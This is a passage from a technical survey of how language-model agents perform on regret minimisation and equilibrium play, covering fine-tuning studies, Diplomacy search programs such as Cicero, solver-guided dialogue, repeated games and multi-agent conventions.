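| Uniformly distributed | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 227 | 122 | 55 |
| Wave | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 187 | 140 | 54 |

After training, the model's average regret was below the algorithm's for two of the three types of reward. But for all three types, the regret in its worst run was about twice that in the algorithm's worst run or more, and a no-regret guarantee is about the worst case. When the models saw only the payoff of the action they had chosen, the evidence for improvement was weaker. Qwen3-8B's worst regret over 100 episodes fell from 228 to 187, compared with 55 for a standard algorithm, and the final regrets before and after training did not differ significantly.

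Models don't always act on their own reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 reasoned correctly in 87 per cent of cases about how to balance trying new actions against using the best one so far. In 58 per cent of those cases, it still picked the action with the best record. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning lowered regret for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions in tasks with 5, 10 and 20 actions.

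These fine-tuning studies use external regret in tasks with a single learner. Park and Ozdaglar extended regret-loss to swap regret, but in tiny attention networks rather than language models. Their network has one component for each action, which outputs what to play instead of that action. A final step finds the fixed point of these outputs.

The trained network played repeated games of a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors. After 20 episodes, the most a player could have gained on average by replacing one action with another was 0.063, compared with 0.111 for players who chose uniformly at random and 0.062 for a classical swap-regret algorithm. The result depended on multiplying the learned weights by three before play, a correction fixed in advance. Without it, the gain was 0.097. The paper's theorem shows that the classical algorithm is a point where training could come to rest,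 but not that training always reaches it.

### Equilibrium search inside negotiating programs

Negotiating programs used regret minimisation before anyone measured the regret of language models. In the full version of Diplomacy, players discuss alliances and then reveal their orders at the same time. From 2020, researchers at what is now Meta built programs that treated each turn as a one-shot game. A neural network trained on human games generated a short list of plausible orders for every player. The program then simulated the turn many times. Each time, the simulated players chose orders by regret matching, with probabilities proportional to their positive external regrets, and another network estimated the value of the resulting position.

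This search meets the premises of the theorems because the same turn repeats, the program can estimate the payoff of every order on the list, and all the simulated players adapt. The record of simulated play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the simplified turn. But the real opponents take no part in the search, and the program plays only its own part of the result.

A program that searches for equilibrium alone may also expect conventions that people do not follow, as DORA seems to have done. Later programs therefore penalised strategies for straying from human habits. If a human would choose order a with probability h(a), and v(a) is the order's estimated value, the penalised best reply chooses a with probability proportional to

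h(a) · exp(v(a) / λ).

Suppose people choose one order 90 per cent of the time and another, worth 1 more, 10 per cent of the time. The program chooses the better order 23 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 94 per cent of the time with λ = 0.2.

Meta's Cicero, from November 2022, combined this kind of search with a language model. It used the other players' messages to update its predictions of their orders, and it used its own planned orders to guide the messages it wrote. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. This was a milestone at the time, but it is not evidence of convergence, because Cicero did not update its strategy between league games. Its score also measures how well it did against people, not how close the players were to equilibrium.

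*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applied equilibrium search to the conversation itself, turning short dialogues between two copies of Google's PaLM 2 into game trees. Each move is an instruction to the model about, for example, which day to propose for a meeting, whether to sound assertive or submissive when trading fruit, or which style of argument to use in a debate. The model then writes the message, and another model scores the outcome for each side. Counterfactual regret minimisation solves the tree, and the solution determines which instruction the model follows.

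Over 200 games of each kind, switching from unguided play to the solver's advice gained a player an average of 0.106 in debates, 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. When both players followed the advice, a player could gain only 0.024, 0.010 and 0.009, respectively, by deviating. The guided strategies were therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, although outside zero-sum games the method guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

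However, this equilibrium is defined over instructions, and players could deviate only to others on the list, while a real negotiator can write anything. The models also did not follow instructions perfectly. In debates, a checking model recognised the intended style in 75 out of 100 messages. Gemp and colleagues also tried a second solver that can add new instructions, but only a limited number.

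*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses counterfactual regret to train a language model. A solver computes the regret of each possible action at a decision point, and the model receives a higher reward for actions with higher regret, meaning actions that should have been chosen more often. The regrets come from the solver's play, so they do not measure the language model's own regret.

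### Language models in repeated games

Language models choosing for themselves often depart from equilibrium play, in ways that vary with the model and the wording of their instructions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models in bargaining and negotiation tasks followed plausible rules of thumb but behaved differently after small changes to the instructions. In repeated games, cooperation sometimes emerged but was fragile. In simulated markets, some agents kept prices above the competitive level, as simpler pricing algorithms do.

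*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in both of its games when they had the opportunity. Agents that cooperate can have high external regret and still do well, as when a player cooperates with an opponent who plays tit-for-tat. Most models could play a best response when instructed to in the prompt, but the strategic decision then came from the prompt rather than the model.

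Multiplying all payoffs in a game by the same positive number changes neither its equilibria nor which actions a player regrets. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how the cooperation of five models varied over ten payoff scales. The models reacted differently. GPT-5.4 Nano's pattern had a correlation of 0.85 with Grok 4.20's but −0.72 with Qwen3's, and the average correlation over all pairs was −0.10. Neither an equilibrium analysis of the payoffs nor an average over models would show these differences.

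Kang's own theorem gives a more optimistic result for agents that form beliefs about the others' strategies from past play, sample one possible strategy from those beliefs, and play the best long-run reply to it. In an endlessly repeated game, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game along the path that play actually takes. This equilibrium accounts for how opponents would later react to a change in strategy, which external regret leaves out.

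The theorem makes strong assumptions about beliefs, so it is consistent with the result that uncoupled learning cannot always reach Nash equilibrium. Each agent must start by giving some weight to the strategies the others actually use. Earlier work had shown that players cannot in general hold such beliefs and also reply optimally after every possible history, so Kang requires accuracy only along the actual path of play. The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Agents from different developers may not satisfy the assumption about beliefs, because the strategies one agent considers possible for its partner may not include the one the partner uses.

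Kang tested three versions of Qwen 3.5-27B, each playing against itself in five repeated games. The first was the unmodified model, the second predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it, and the third used the method from the theorem. The results matched the theory's predictions. Looking one move ahead was often enough to reach an equilibrium of a single episode, but not to sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards, such as cooperation through tit-for-tat.

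### Choosing among conventions

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that clashing conventions are a main reason teams of language models often do no better than a single strong model that makes several attempts. A small change in a prompt may lead one agent to divide up the work while another expects everyone to solve the whole problem and then debate. Xie and colleagues prove that if agents keep choosing badly between conventions, their total regret can grow in proportion to time, however much they communicate.

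Their remedy, published in June 2026, rewards each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. The size of this reward, called the temperature, can differ between agents and situations. When the temperature is high enough relative to how strongly the agents affect one another, there is only one equilibrium, and a suitable learning rule approaches it quickly. The theorem then bounds the agents' total *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over what the agents do not know.

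Agents can coordinate poorly even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose two agents each choose action a or b and receive a reward of 1 if they match. With a temperature of 0.6, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, so they match half the time. If the reward for matching on a is raised to 1.2, each chooses a in 74 per cent of episodes, and they match in about 62 per cent. A unique equilibrium is useful only if the task or the agents' starting behaviour favours one convention strongly enough, or if the temperature can later fall without the agents settling on different conventions.

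Xie and colleagues built two versions, one that learns which prompts to give the models without changing their weights and one that fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, these versions improved on comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively. The gains suggest that the approach helps agents on the same team. They do not show that the theorem explains the improvement, because its condition can be too strict for large language models, and Xie and colleagues treat it mainly as a guide to design. The results also provide little evidence about agents that negotiate for competing owners.

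### Regret over several moves

The experiments satisfy different premises of the convergence theorems.

| Study | Does the same game repeat? | Does an agent learn what untaken actions would have paid? | How do agents adapt? | What does the study measure or bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Liu and colleagues | Yes, in the games | Yes | In context | External regret |
| Goodyear and colleagues | Yes | Half of the versions report regret | In context | Closeness to equilibrium |
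| Park, Chen and colleagues | No other players | Yes in some tasks | Retraining, then in context | External regret |
| *LLMs are Greedy Agents* | No other players | No | Retraining, then in context | External regret |
| Park and Ozdaglar | Yes | Yes | Retraining, then from the record of play | Gains from fixed actions and from swaps |
| Gemp and colleagues | Yes, inside the solver | Yes, as estimates | Solver's advice in the prompt | Gain from deviating |
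| Kang | Yes | Known payoffs in one version, learned in another | In context | Closeness to Nash equilibrium |
| Xie and colleagues | Not exactly, because tasks vary | Not directly | Learned prompts or retraining | Task accuracy; Bayesian regret in theory |

None of these studies measures trigger regret or the regret for each signal history that forgiving equilibria require, and no other published study of language-model agents seems to either. All the direct measurements of regret come from episodes with a single move, so they don't show whether a model that negotiates over many rounds would have gained by abandoning its plan halfway.

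Lee and colleagues estimate swap regret for agents that are not language models, in tasks with many moves. They change one action and assume the agent then returns to its current strategy. This can miss a gain that requires two changes, as in the game In or Out.

An evaluator could measure trigger regret by replaying a negotiation. A language model does not store a complete plan, so the evaluator would give it each possible history in turn and record what it does. In the four-round haggle, the buyer has 30 information sets, so 30 queries reveal its whole plan for one episode. The evaluator would also need to query the seller, because the buyer's regret depends on the prices the seller would have asked. With twenty rounds, the buyer's plan alone would take more than two million queries, so the evaluator would have to estimate regret from a sample of histories.
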